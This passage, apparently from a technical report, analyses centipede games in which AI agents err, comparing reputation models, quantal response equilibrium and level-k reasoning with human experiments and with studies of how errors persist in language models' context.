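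Kreps and Wilson, and also Milgrom and Roberts, had developed this method on Selten's chain-store game. Suppose the chain has probability *p* of being a type that always fights. In the last town, a healthy chain cooperates, so the competitor stays out only if the probability of the fighting type is at least 1/2. In the town before that, a healthy chain sometimes fights to keep the last competitor in doubt. This doubles the total chance of a fight, so the competitor there stays out if the probability of the fighting type is at least 1/4. The threshold halves with each earlier town.

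With 20 towns, a one-in-a-million suspicion that the chain is faulty is enough to keep the first competitor out. If the suspicion is 1 percent, the prospect of a fight keeps the first 14 competitors out, and a healthy chain earns 82 on average instead of 40. Selten found deterrence more convincing than backward induction, and here deterrence is rational even though the healthy chain's payoffs are unchanged.

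### The assumed fault determines the result

An analyst using this method must choose the faulty type, and the choice can determine the predicted outcome. In the reference game, a faulty player 2 that always passes gives a threshold of 1/49 for player 1's first move. If the faulty type instead passes at node 2 but takes at node 4, player 1 always takes at node 3 and a healthy player 2 has no reason to imitate the fault, so the threshold is 1/7. If the faulty type takes at node 2 but would pass at node 4, the game ends before the fault can matter, and player 1 takes at node 1 for any *p*.

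Kreps and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that their approach needs the "right kind" of incomplete information. They also try a version in which the only doubt is about payoffs, since a player might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. If only one player is in doubt about the other, both defect in every round of every sequential equilibrium. If each has a small doubt about the other, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but others have no lasting cooperation.

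Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects to assuming before play starts that some players are irrational. Players may all be rational and still mistakenly doubt each other's rationality, but the equilibrium calculation requires player 1's suspicion to match the real frequency of faults.

An operator can often run an AI agent many times to see which errors it makes, rather than inventing a faulty type. This helps only with faults that appear in testing, and small differences between faults can change the prediction. For example, an agent that passes at nodes 2 and 4 and one that passes only at node 2 behave identically until node 4.

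### Experiments with people

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that reputation explains the early passing in their 1992 centipede experiment. If participants think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist, then in equilibrium they choose at random in the early rounds and become more likely to take as the pots grow.

An opponent can profit from an altruist's deliberate pass in the same way as from a mistaken one. Engineering & Science describes the incentive for selfish players to pose as altruists by passing. The opponent may then pass once too, planning to take the pot on their next turn, which gives the first player a chance to take a bigger pot before then.

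The reference game shows the same pattern at *p* = 5 percent, although only player 2 can be faulty there. Player 1 never takes at node 1, player 2 takes in 65 percent of the games that reach node 2, and the taking rate at nodes 3 and 4 is 86 percent. The magazine also reports that groups of students differed, and that those from Caltech took so quickly that they left very little data on the late rounds.

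Hu and colleagues list many later experiments that confirmed the departure from equilibrium with different game lengths, payoffs and groups of participants, and with more than two players. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total payoff constant, so passing could no longer benefit both players. The equilibrium outcome was also the fair one. Participants still often failed to choose it, so an altruistic wish to increase the joint payoff cannot be the whole explanation.

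Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model more directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Participants played 20 separate prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. In a control treatment, participants changed partners constantly, so they could not build a reputation. The comparison gave significant evidence of reputation-building, but reputation alone could not explain all the cooperation, especially near the end. Andreoni and Miller estimated that about 20 percent of participants would have to be real altruists. In the reference game, if 20 percent of player 2s always passed, healthy agents would pass at every node before the last.

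Wang asked participants what they believed instead of inferring it from their moves. In each of two versions of a three-node game, 60 students played 450 games. The total payoff grew in one version and stayed constant in the other. First movers predicted their partner's choice. Second movers estimated how likely each of the first mover's possible plans was, and did so again if the first mover passed.

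Participants did not always choose the best reply to their stated beliefs, but they did so at a rate not significantly below 80 percent. They expected each other to do so less often. Second movers who saw a pass seldom still believed both that the first mover was rational and that the first mover thought them rational. This supports the reputation models' assumption that people treat a pass as evidence about the player, but it doesn't show which faulty type they have in mind.

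*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of chess players, who are used to working backwards from the end of a game. The studies reached conflicting conclusions. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that stronger chess players exploited weaker players' departures from equilibrium in the centipede game. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) had their participants play both the centipede game and Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. They found that skill at backward induction in Race to 100 was unrelated to stopping early in the centipede game.

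We would expect the second finding if players doubt each other. In Race to 100, a player in a winning position can win against any opponent, faulty or not, so the player's beliefs about the opponent don't matter. In the reference game, a player 1 who reasons perfectly should pass if the chance that player 2 is faulty is above 1/49, so passing is poor evidence that someone can't reason backwards.

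Wang criticises both chess studies for assuming that rationality is common knowledge among chess players, an assumption no experiment can verify. Levitt and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure sophistication should use games of pure skill. The same advice applies to tests of AI agents, because a centipede game measures an agent's reasoning and its opinion of the opponent together.

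### Whether language models' errors persist

An agent built on a language model usually receives a record of its earlier outputs, called the context, before each action. An error in the context can therefore persist by influencing later actions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with a very simple task. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add the word's number to a running total. The researchers scored only the latest addition, so an earlier mistake in the total did not count again. They then replaced some earlier answers in the record with wrong ones.

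The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was also true of very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect when the record had no errors. When the experimenters showed a smaller model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. These errors are lapses, because their influence can end when they drop out of the context.

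Alibaba's Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or that the models may have treated each turn afresh because the record left out their earlier reasoning.

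Later work suggests that extended reasoning does not fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems paired with wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 19 percent. GPT-5's fell from 87.5 to 82 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94 to 90 percent. The strongest models lost no accuracy on some other problem sets.

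Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Their new attempts at an arithmetic puzzle were still closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without it. A few selected models produced the wrong solutions, so most of the models were given another model's errors. The experiment therefore measures how errors in the context spread, including errors by an opponent or a colleague.

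In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed models wrong answers, presented either as the model's own earlier replies or as a user's suggestion. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. In further tests on small open models, it fell by at least another 14 percent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. If the same holds for agents in a game, a lapse becomes harder to end the longer it lasts, and assuming a fixed chance that it continues would understate the risk in long games.

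Conversations show a similar pattern, though researchers disagree about the cause. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. On average, 15 models performed 39 percent worse than when they got everything at once. Their best attempts were only a little worse, but results varied far more from one attempt to the next. Laban and Hayashi concluded that models commit to an answer too early, rely on it too heavily and fail to recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of ability.

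Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how models' own earlier replies affect their final answers by editing finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures.

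Earlier replies therefore sustain some failures and prevent others. Removing them raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all models and tasks, and made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. When Li and colleagues replaced single replies and ran 60 of the most influential changes three times with the same settings, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

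The evidence from agents on longer tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. They caution that deciding which steps in these tasks were correct is often a matter of judgement.

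Given these results, independent errors are a poor default assumption for language-model agents, particularly weaker ones and those that answer without extended reasoning. But none of the experiments measured how often an agent that passed by mistake at one node passes again at the next. Choosing between 32 and 16 is also much easier than competition mathematics, so the figures don't apply to the reference game.

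### Testing for persistence in logs

Logs of a centipede game are poorly suited to measuring whether player 2's errors last. An operator could count how often a mistaken pass at node 2 is followed by another at node 4. But correctly taking at node 2 ends the game, so the logs contain no games in which player 2 reaches node 4 after a correct choice. And if player 1 takes at node 3, the operator can't observe what player 2 would have done at node 4.

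*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes a way to make the missing comparison. For each wrong answer, it records an error signature, which on coding problems is the full feedback from the failed test. It then compares how often the next answer has the same signature with how often that signature appears among 24 independent answers to the same problem. The independent answers must be to the same problem because a hard problem produces repeated errors even if no error causes another.

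In the reference game, the operator can start player 2 at node 4 many times, with a record that shows player 2's own mistaken pass at node 2 in some runs and a neutral entry in its place in the others. If player 2 passes more often when the record shows the mistake, the record is prolonging the error, and clearing or editing the record should help. If some versions of the agent pass too often even with a neutral record, they are behaving like faulty types.

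To choose well at node 3, player 1 needs to know how often the agents it might face repeat an error, whatever the reason, but an operator who wants to repair the agent needs to know the reason. Suppose one agent in fifty always passes and the rest never err. An unintended pass at node 2 then predicts a pass at node 4 with certainty. Editing the record would still change nothing, because no error causes another.

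Ordinary logs would also have to be very large. At an error rate of 2 percent, a thousand games contain about 20 mistaken passes at node 2. Even if player 1 let all of those games continue, a repeat rate of 1/8 would produce an average of only two or three second passes. Independent errors would produce an average of 0.4, but would produce two or more in about 6 percent of logs that size. With five thousand games, the averages would be about 12 and 2, which are much easier to tell apart.

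Some of the passes at node 2 may also be deliberate. A healthy agent that passes to look faulty will take at node 4, so counting its passes as errors makes errors seem less persistent than they are. If the agent records its intended move before acting, the operator can tell deliberate passes from errors. Player 1 can't see that record and has to respond to the mixture of both.

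## Errors that depend on what they cost: quantal response equilibrium

In the reference game, player 2 loses 16 by passing at node 4. Player 1 loses at most 2 by passing at node 1, because player 1 gives up 4 but still gets 2 if player 2 takes next. Independent slips happen at the same rate at both nodes. But an agent that takes more care when more is at stake will err more often at node 1, and opponents who know this will plan for it.

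In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best, and they correctly expect the same of everyone else. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 for games with simultaneous moves. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended it to sequential games by applying it to the agent normal form, in which each decision point has its own agent. At node 2, player 2 therefore allows for player 1's possible error at node 3 and its own at node 4.

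### The logit formula

In most applications, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*L* × the action's expected payoff), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. At a node with two actions, the probability of passing is

1 / (1 + exp(*L* × (value of taking − value of passing))).

The number *L* measures the player's precision. If *L* is zero, the player chooses at random, whatever the payoffs. As *L* goes to infinity, the player's choice approaches an exact best reply. In between, a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. At *L* = 0.3, a player makes a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 about 43 percent of the time, by 4 about 23 percent of the time, and by 16 less than 1 percent of the time. The model treats errors at different nodes as independent.

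### Working back through the reference game

With *L* = 0.3 for both players, the calculation starts at the last node as usual.

- **Node 4:** Passing costs player 2 16, so player 2 passes with probability 1/(1 + exp(4.8)), or 0.0082.
- **Node 3:** Passing is worth 8 × 0.9918 + 64 × 0.0082 = 8.46 to player 1, against 16 for taking. Player 1 passes with probability 0.094.
- **Node 2:** Reaching node 4 is worth 31.87 to player 2, slightly less than 32 because player 2 may err there. Passing is therefore worth 4 × 0.906 + 31.87 × 0.094 = 6.63, against 8 for taking. Player 2 passes with probability 0.40.
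- **Node 1:** Reaching node 3 is worth 15.29 to player 1. Passing is worth 2 × 0.60 + 15.29 × 0.40 = 7.29, against 4 for taking. Player 1 passes with probability 0.73.

The table gives the probability of passing at each node for several values of *L*.

| Node | *L* = 0 | *L* = 0.1 | *L* = 0.3 | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
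| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | near 0 |

Small errors late in the game lead to a lot of passing early on, for two reasons. The stakes halve with each step back, so the same precision produces more errors. Later errors also reduce the expected loss from passing earlier. At *L* = 0.3, player 1's 9 percent error rate at node 3 reduces player 2's expected loss from passing at node 2 from 4 to 1.37, so player 2 passes 40 percent of the time. Player 1 does better by passing at node 1 if the chance that player 2 passes at node 2 is above about 1/7.

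At *L* = 0.5, player 2 would err at node 4 about three times in ten thousand, yet player 1 passes at node 1 in half of all games. Passing at node 1 is a mistake only when *L* is above about 0.51. An operator who tested these agents at the last two nodes would find them very reliable and might wrongly conclude that play would follow backward induction.

More precision can also move play further from the backward induction outcome. As *L* rises from 0 to about 0.2, the chance that player 1 passes at node 1 rises from 50 to 76 percent, because player 1 gets better at noticing that passing has the higher expected payoff. The chance then falls as *L* rises further.

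In *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Rampal and Stragliotto (2023) let players differ in skill, which here means that each has a separate *L*. When both players have an *L* of 0.3, player 1 passes 73 percent of the time at node 1. If player 1 never errs and player 2's *L* is still 0.3, player 1 always passes there. A player 1 who never errs takes at node 1 only if player 2's *L* is above about 0.45.

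Rampal and Stragliotto also consider players who are unsure of each other's skill and update their beliefs during the game. A pass at node 2 then suggests that player 2 has a low *L* and is more likely to pass again at node 4. If player 2's skill were known, errors at the two nodes would be independent, so the first would not help predict the second.

As *L* grows, the logit version converges to a single sequential equilibrium in almost all games. In the one-move variant of Perea's game, player 2 should choose *e*, as under proper equilibrium, because the mistake that loses more payoff becomes much rarer as *L* grows. Unlike proper equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium also makes predictions for players whose errors are not negligible.

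### How well it fits human play

*Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) lists corrected estimates for McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 centipede experiment. The four-move game is the reference game with payoffs in units of ten cents, so its best-fitting precision of 1.70 per dollar is an *L* of 0.17. The table gives the percentage of movers who took at each node.

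| Node | People | Logit model | Logit model with 4% who always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |

With only one adjustable number, the logit model reproduces the rise in taking as the pots grow. But it predicts over three times the observed rate of taking at node 1, and too much at node 4. McKelvey and Palfrey concluded in 1998 that the model could account for behaviour that researchers had attributed to altruism. The last column suggests that altruism still matters, because adding a few players who always pass raises the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, from −424.9 to −402.5, a large gain for one extra number. A model that reduces to a coin flip at every node scores −527.0.

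Adding those players also raises the estimated precision from 1.70 to 3.31 per dollar. In the simpler model, some of their deliberate passing was counted as carelessness by everyone. The same could happen with AI agents if an analyst fitted a single *L* to a group of accurate agents that included a few faulty ones.

The experiment's six-move game is a harder test, because its pots double two more times. At the precision estimated from the four-move game, the logit model predicts taking rates of 24, 31 and 67 percent at the first three nodes, but people took 1, 7 and 21 percent of the time. The model's prediction changes little from the four-move game, because the stakes at the added nodes are so large that it predicts almost no errors there. The reputation model instead predicts that extra moves encourage early passing, as they did in the experiment.

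The precision has to fall to 0.61 per dollar to fit the six-move game. Part of the problem shows at the last node, where players don't need to predict anyone else's behaviour. In the four-move game, 14 of the 57 people who reached that node passed, giving up $1.60 each. In the six-move game, 4 of 26 (15 percent) passed, giving up $6.40 each. A precision that fits the first rate predicts that about 1 percent would pass at the higher stakes. The samples are small, but some people apparently pass whatever it costs them.

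The constant-sum experiment by Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey gave quantal response equilibrium stronger support. The total stayed the same, but the players' shares became more unequal with each pass, so mistakes cost more as the game went on. Of the models compared, one of which was a learning model, quantal response equilibrium best explained the data, including the increase in taking during a game.

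Quantal response equilibrium also predicts that the way players enter their choices affects the outcome. Suppose player 1 has an *L* of zero and so chooses at random. Player 1 takes at node 1 half the time when choosing node by node, but a third of the time when choosing among the three plans "take at node 1", "take at node 3" and "always pass". Standard equilibrium theory treats the two procedures as equivalent.

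Hu and colleagues tested for such differences with 192 people, who each played six centipede games in three ways: turn by turn, by stating a choice for every node in advance, and by choosing in advance where to stop. On average, games ended at stage 4.00 when people chose a stopping point and at stage 3.86 under each of the other methods, a small but statistically significant difference. A model combining noisy choices with limited depth of reasoning fitted these data better than quantal response equilibrium. A forecast for an AI agent may likewise depend on whether the agent submits a plan or chooses its moves turn by turn.

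### What a good fit proves

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argue that a good fit to data may be very weak evidence for the theory. The general theory assumes that players add a random error, zero on average, to the payoff of each action and then choose the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors for different actions are drawn independently from one particular distribution.

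Haile and colleagues prove that, with weaker assumptions about the errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in a finite simultaneous-move game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. Letting the errors for different actions have different distributions is enough, and so is keeping the distributions the same but letting the errors depend on each other.

Suppose, for example, that we want player 2 to pass 90 percent of the time at node 4 of the reference game, although the payoff is 16 for passing and 32 for taking. Let the error on passing be +18 with probability 0.9 and −162 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and let taking have no error. Passing then appears worth 34 in nine cases out of ten, and player 2 passes in those cases. Similar errors at the other nodes could produce any passing rates between 0 and 1.

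Haile and colleagues concluded that a good fit is informative to the extent that the assumptions about the errors rule out some patterns of behavior, not that the theory is wrong. The logit version rules out a lot, since one number determines all four passing rates in the reference game.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey responded in 2005 with regular quantal response equilibrium, which restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must vary continuously with expected payoffs. Raising an action's expected payoff must make that action more likely, and actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than actions with lower ones. The last condition rules out the example at node 4, whatever formula the analyst uses.

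Human play in the four-move game seems to violate this condition. About 25 percent of the people who reached node 4 passed. At that rate, passing at node 3 was worth 21.8 to player 1, against 16 for taking. Regular quantal response equilibrium therefore requires player 1 to pass there more than half the time, but people passed only 36 percent of the time. The 25 percent comes from 57 games, so chance may explain part of the conflict. Player 1 may also have underestimated how often player 2 would pass, but in quantal response equilibrium players estimate this correctly.

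Haile and colleagues recommend testing the theory across related games while limiting how the errors can change between them. The logit version with a fixed *L* does badly on this test. McKelvey and Palfrey give ranges for the precision of 1.54 to 1.87 in the four-move game and 0.55 to 0.64 in the six-move game, so an *L* measured in one centipede game may not apply even to a longer version of the same game.

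### Estimating precision for language models

An operator who knew an AI agent's *L* could look up a forecast in the table for the reference game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, give several reasons why an estimate of *L* would be hard to use this way. Their study covers 1,855 games among seven language models. Its first version, released in March 2026, presented *L* as a measure of strategic sophistication. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that interpretation and many of the results after checking the raw transcripts.

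One problem is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next piece of text. Temperature enters the choice probabilities in the same way as *L*, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot separate the model's preferences from the effect of temperature. If the logit formula described two agents exactly, halving the temperature would double their *L*. Doubling *L* from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce passing at node 1 of the reference game from 73 to 40 percent, even though the models had not changed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at a temperature of 1. They tried four temperatures with one model, but ten games at each were too few to be conclusive.

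The estimate of *L* also depends on the payoff scale. If an agent behaves identically when every payoff is ten times larger, its fitted *L* falls to a tenth of its earlier value. A constant *L* would imply that the agent makes fewer errors at the larger payoffs. An analyst cannot assume that a language model makes fewer errors just because the numbers in its prompt are bigger.

A fitted *L* also depends on what the analyst assumes the agent believes. In their prisoner's dilemma, Pechon-Elkins and Chun assumed that each model initially expected its opponent to cooperate half the time and updated this expectation by a fixed rule. They also assumed a particular value for future cooperation. The fitted *L* was zero for all six models with usable data, which would normally mean random choice, yet these models cooperated in most rounds. Under the assumed beliefs and values, defecting usually looked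 better against a cooperative opponent, so no positive *L* could explain the cooperation.

The models played this game for 15 rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the ten-round example. The first version of the study compared their cooperation with the backward induction prediction of defection in every round. But the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total. Backward induction requires a known last round, so the corrected cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent are not evidence that the models failed at it.

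Another correction concerns Kimi K2. In this game, 78 percent of its replies were empty because it had used up its 1,024-token allowance on hidden reasoning, and the software recorded each empty reply as a defection. The model had therefore only seemed to time its defections strategically, and its fitted *L* of 1.10 described this default rather than its choices.

In the study's bluffing game, five models gave enough real answers to estimate *L*. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 1.11, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against treating even these figures as a measure of rationality. In games left out of the fitting, a single bluffing rate for each model predicted whether it would bluff at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in only 11 percent of the relevant rounds, and the quantal response model predicted its choices no better than a coin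 flip.

Rewording the rules without changing the payoffs raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed close to 59 percent. The cause is uncertain, because the new versions dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the permitted claims more prominently. Whatever the cause, an estimate of *L* from one prompt may not apply to another.

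### Noisy choices and beliefs about the opponent

Quantal response equilibrium assumes both that players choose noisily and that they predict each other's noise correctly. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) compared it with models that drop the second assumption. They gave four open-weight language models all 144 possible games in which two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes. Each game was played once, with simultaneous choices, and appeared in four formats that varied the labels and the order of the options.

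They fitted seven behavioural models to some of the games and used them to predict choices in the rest. Quantal response equilibrium was not the best predictor for any language model. Quantal level-*k* predicted best for both versions of Qwen2.5, for Llama 3.1 and for a large human sample. It keeps the noisy choices but has players assume that their opponents reason fewer steps ahead than they do. For GPT-OSS-120B, a related model predicted slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

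Ferraz and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could usually identify which action a model's own payoffs favoured, but did little or no better than chance for the opponent's payoffs. This is a concern for backward induction, because player 1 must work out what player 2 will want at node 4. However, a simple classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complex form, and the games in the study had no sequence of moves.

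Their estimates show again that a higher *L* need not mean better play. They measured how strongly each model's choices responded to expected payoffs against an opponent who picks at random. This estimate was about 2 for both Qwen models and Llama, and 0.87 for GPT-OSS. Yet GPT-OSS played closest to equilibrium in games solvable by eliminating dominated actions. Its estimate was lower because it often chose the equilibrium action even when another action had a higher expected payoff against a random opponent.

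Ferraz and colleagues turned off random sampling, so each model always gave its most likely answer. The noise in their estimates therefore comes from misjudgements that vary between games and formats, not from chance. An agent run this way that passes at node 4 of the reference game should pass again if given the same prompt. Quantal response equilibrium might still describe the agent's average behaviour over many prompts, but an opponent that faced it twice could learn to expect the mistake.

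## Limited lookahead and limited depth of reasoning

An agent that always makes the move it intends may still pass at node 1, because it stopped analysing the game too soon. The backward solution starts at node 4, so an agent that doesn't look that far can't begin the calculation. Such errors are systematic, and an opponent who knows how far the agent looks can predict them.

Suppose an agent examines only a few nodes, including its current one, and values play beyond them at the average of the payoffs still possible. With a two-node view, player 1 at node 1 can see only as far as player 2's choice at node 2. Passing there looks worth about 17 to player 2, while taking is worth 8, so player 1 expects player 2 to pass. Player 1 then passes too, because its own possible payoffs after that average about 29. At node 2, player 2 reasons the same way and passes. At node 3, player 1 can see node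 4, realises that player 2 will take there, and takes 16.

In the reference game, an agent like this takes as soon as it can see the last node. With a three-node view, player 2 takes at node 2. Player 1 needs a four-node view to take at node 1. Two agents with a two-node view end up with 16 and 4, so both do better than under backward induction. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) notes that the economist Philippe Jehiel made a similar observation in 1995 about a different class of games.

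### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models limit how many steps of reasoning players do about each other, rather than how much of the game they see. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the reference game, let level 0 pass half the time at every node. The first four levels then have these plans:

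| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Passes, then takes at node 4 |
| 2 | Passes, then takes at node 3 | Passes, then takes at node 4 |
| 3 | Passes, then takes at node 3 | Takes at node 2 |
| 4 | Takes at node 1 | Takes at node 2 |

At level 1, player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to pass or take at node 4. Player 1 therefore expects 36 from passing at node 3, compared with 16 from taking, and 19 from passing at node 1, compared with 4 from taking. Player 2 passes at node 2 because it expects 18 from passing, compared with 8 from taking, but it takes at node 4, where it doesn't need to predict another move.

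At level 2, player 1 expects player 2 to take at node 4 and so takes at node 3. Player 2 still expects player 1 to pass every time, and so waits. At level 3, player 2 expects player 1 to take at node 3 and so takes at node 2. Player 1 first expects this at level 4, and so takes at node 1. An agent that sees one, two, three or four nodes would make the same moves.

Deeper reasoning can lower a player's payoff. Against a level-2 player 2, player 1 earns 16 at level 2 but 4 at level 4, because the level-4 player overestimates how deeply its opponent reasons.

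The predictions depend on what the analyst assumes about level 0. Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, describe level 0 as a belief held by level-1 players, since the theory usually assumes that no level-0 players exist. They point out that the theory doesn't explain this belief. If analysts could choose it after seeing the data, they could explain any rationalizable action in a simultaneous-move game as level-1 play. In the reference game, the table is the same for any level 0 that passes with the same probability at every node, provided that probability is more than 1/7. If it is less than 1/7, level 1 already takes at every node.

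Players may also learn during the game that they have misjudged an opponent's level. According to Schipper and Zhou, Ho and Su let players update their estimates only between games, so players keep the same estimate even at nodes that an opponent of that level would never have reached. In Schipper and Zhou's strong level-k, a player always assumes that an opponent has the highest level below the player's own that fits the moves so far. Suppose a level-4 player 1 passes by accident and player 2 passes as well. Under strong level-k, player 1 concludes that player 2 is at level 2, because a level-3 player 2 would have taken. In either version, player 1 expects player 2 to take at node 4 and so takes at node 3.

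### Uncertainty about the opponent's level

In a cognitive hierarchy, players allow for opponents at every level below their own, not just the next one down. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends this idea to sequential games. In its dynamic cognitive hierarchy, players know the true proportions of the levels below theirs but wrongly believe that nobody else is at their own level or higher. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) notes that level-1 players are an exception. They never change their beliefs about levels because they are sure that everyone else is at level 0.

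Applications often assume that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, which has one parameter, the mean level. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Lee and Kader, 2024) gives 1.5 as a typical mean for people. With that mean, 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent are at level 1, 25 percent are at level 2, and the rest are at higher levels.

A level-2 player 1 starts the reference game thinking player 2 has a 40 percent chance of being level 0 and a 60 percent chance of being level 1. Level 0 passes at node 2 half the time and level 1 always passes there, so after seeing a pass, player 1 lowers the chance of level 0 to 25 percent. The chance of another pass at node 4 is then 12.5 percent. This is just below the 1/7 needed to justify passing at node 3, so player 1 takes there.

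More depth doesn't bring play closer to backward induction here. However high player 2's level, it allows for player 1 being at level 0 or 1, so after a pass at node 1 it thinks player 1 has at least a 44 percent chance of passing at node 3. It therefore passes at node 2. Player 1 can count on this, so it passes at node 1. Only level-0 players take at the first two nodes.

The model predicts that players take 11, 11, 56 and 94 percent of the time at the four nodes. In the 1992 experiment, people took 7, 38, 65 and 75 percent of the time. The predictions are roughly right at nodes 1 and 3, but the model can't explain why so many people took at node 2.

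### Asking for a plan in advance

Lin and Palfrey's model predicts that players in centipede games will take later if they must choose a stopping point in advance than if they choose node by node. The difference starts with level-0 players, who choose at random. A level-0 player 2 who picks among three plans passes at node 2 two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time when choosing node by node.

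This changes what a level-2 player 1 does in the reference game when the mean level is 1.5. The chance that player 2 would pass at node 4 after passing at node 2 rises from 12.5 to 15.4 percent, which is above 1/7 (about 14.3 percent), so player 1 plans to pass every time instead of taking at node 3. If players must instead state a choice for every node, including nodes their own plan rules out, a player choosing at random again has a one-half chance of passing at each node, and the model predicts the same play as when players choose node by node.

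Hu and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to test these predictions. They first ran a pilot with 16 people in Taiwan and estimated a mean level of 1.25. They used this estimate to choose six games with six nodes each, two from each of three families. In each pair, the model predicted a large effect for one game and a small effect for the other. The total payoff grew by equal steps in the first family, doubled with each pass in the second and stayed constant in the third. One of the doubling games was a six-node version of the reference game, with rescaled payoffs.

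The main experiment had 192 participants at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. Within each of the three methods, they played each game against a new opponent. Node-by-node play always came last because it was the only method in which participants learned any results before the end.

As the model predicted, games ended later when people chose a stopping point in advance. The difference was only about a seventh of a node, but it was statistically significant against both node-by-node play (*p* = 0.044) and stating a choice for every node (*p* = 0.025). Those two methods differed significantly from each other only in one constant-total game.

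The model's predictions about the size of the effect failed. Compared with node-by-node play, choosing a stopping point delayed the end by 0.12 nodes in the games where the model predicted a large effect and by 0.17 nodes in the others. The model also predicted a large effect in the six-node version of the reference game, but Hu and colleagues found no significant effect there.

They then added noisy choices to the model, as in quantal response equilibrium. The combined model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −3,927, against −4,270 for limited depth alone and −3,986 for noise alone. The estimated mean level rose from 1.25 to 4.03. The model without noise had apparently misclassified some careless choices as shallow reasoning, so estimates of depth are hard to interpret unless the model also includes noise. For people who stated a choice at every node, adding limited depth to the noise-only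 model did not significantly improve the fit.

### Averaging an opponent's moves

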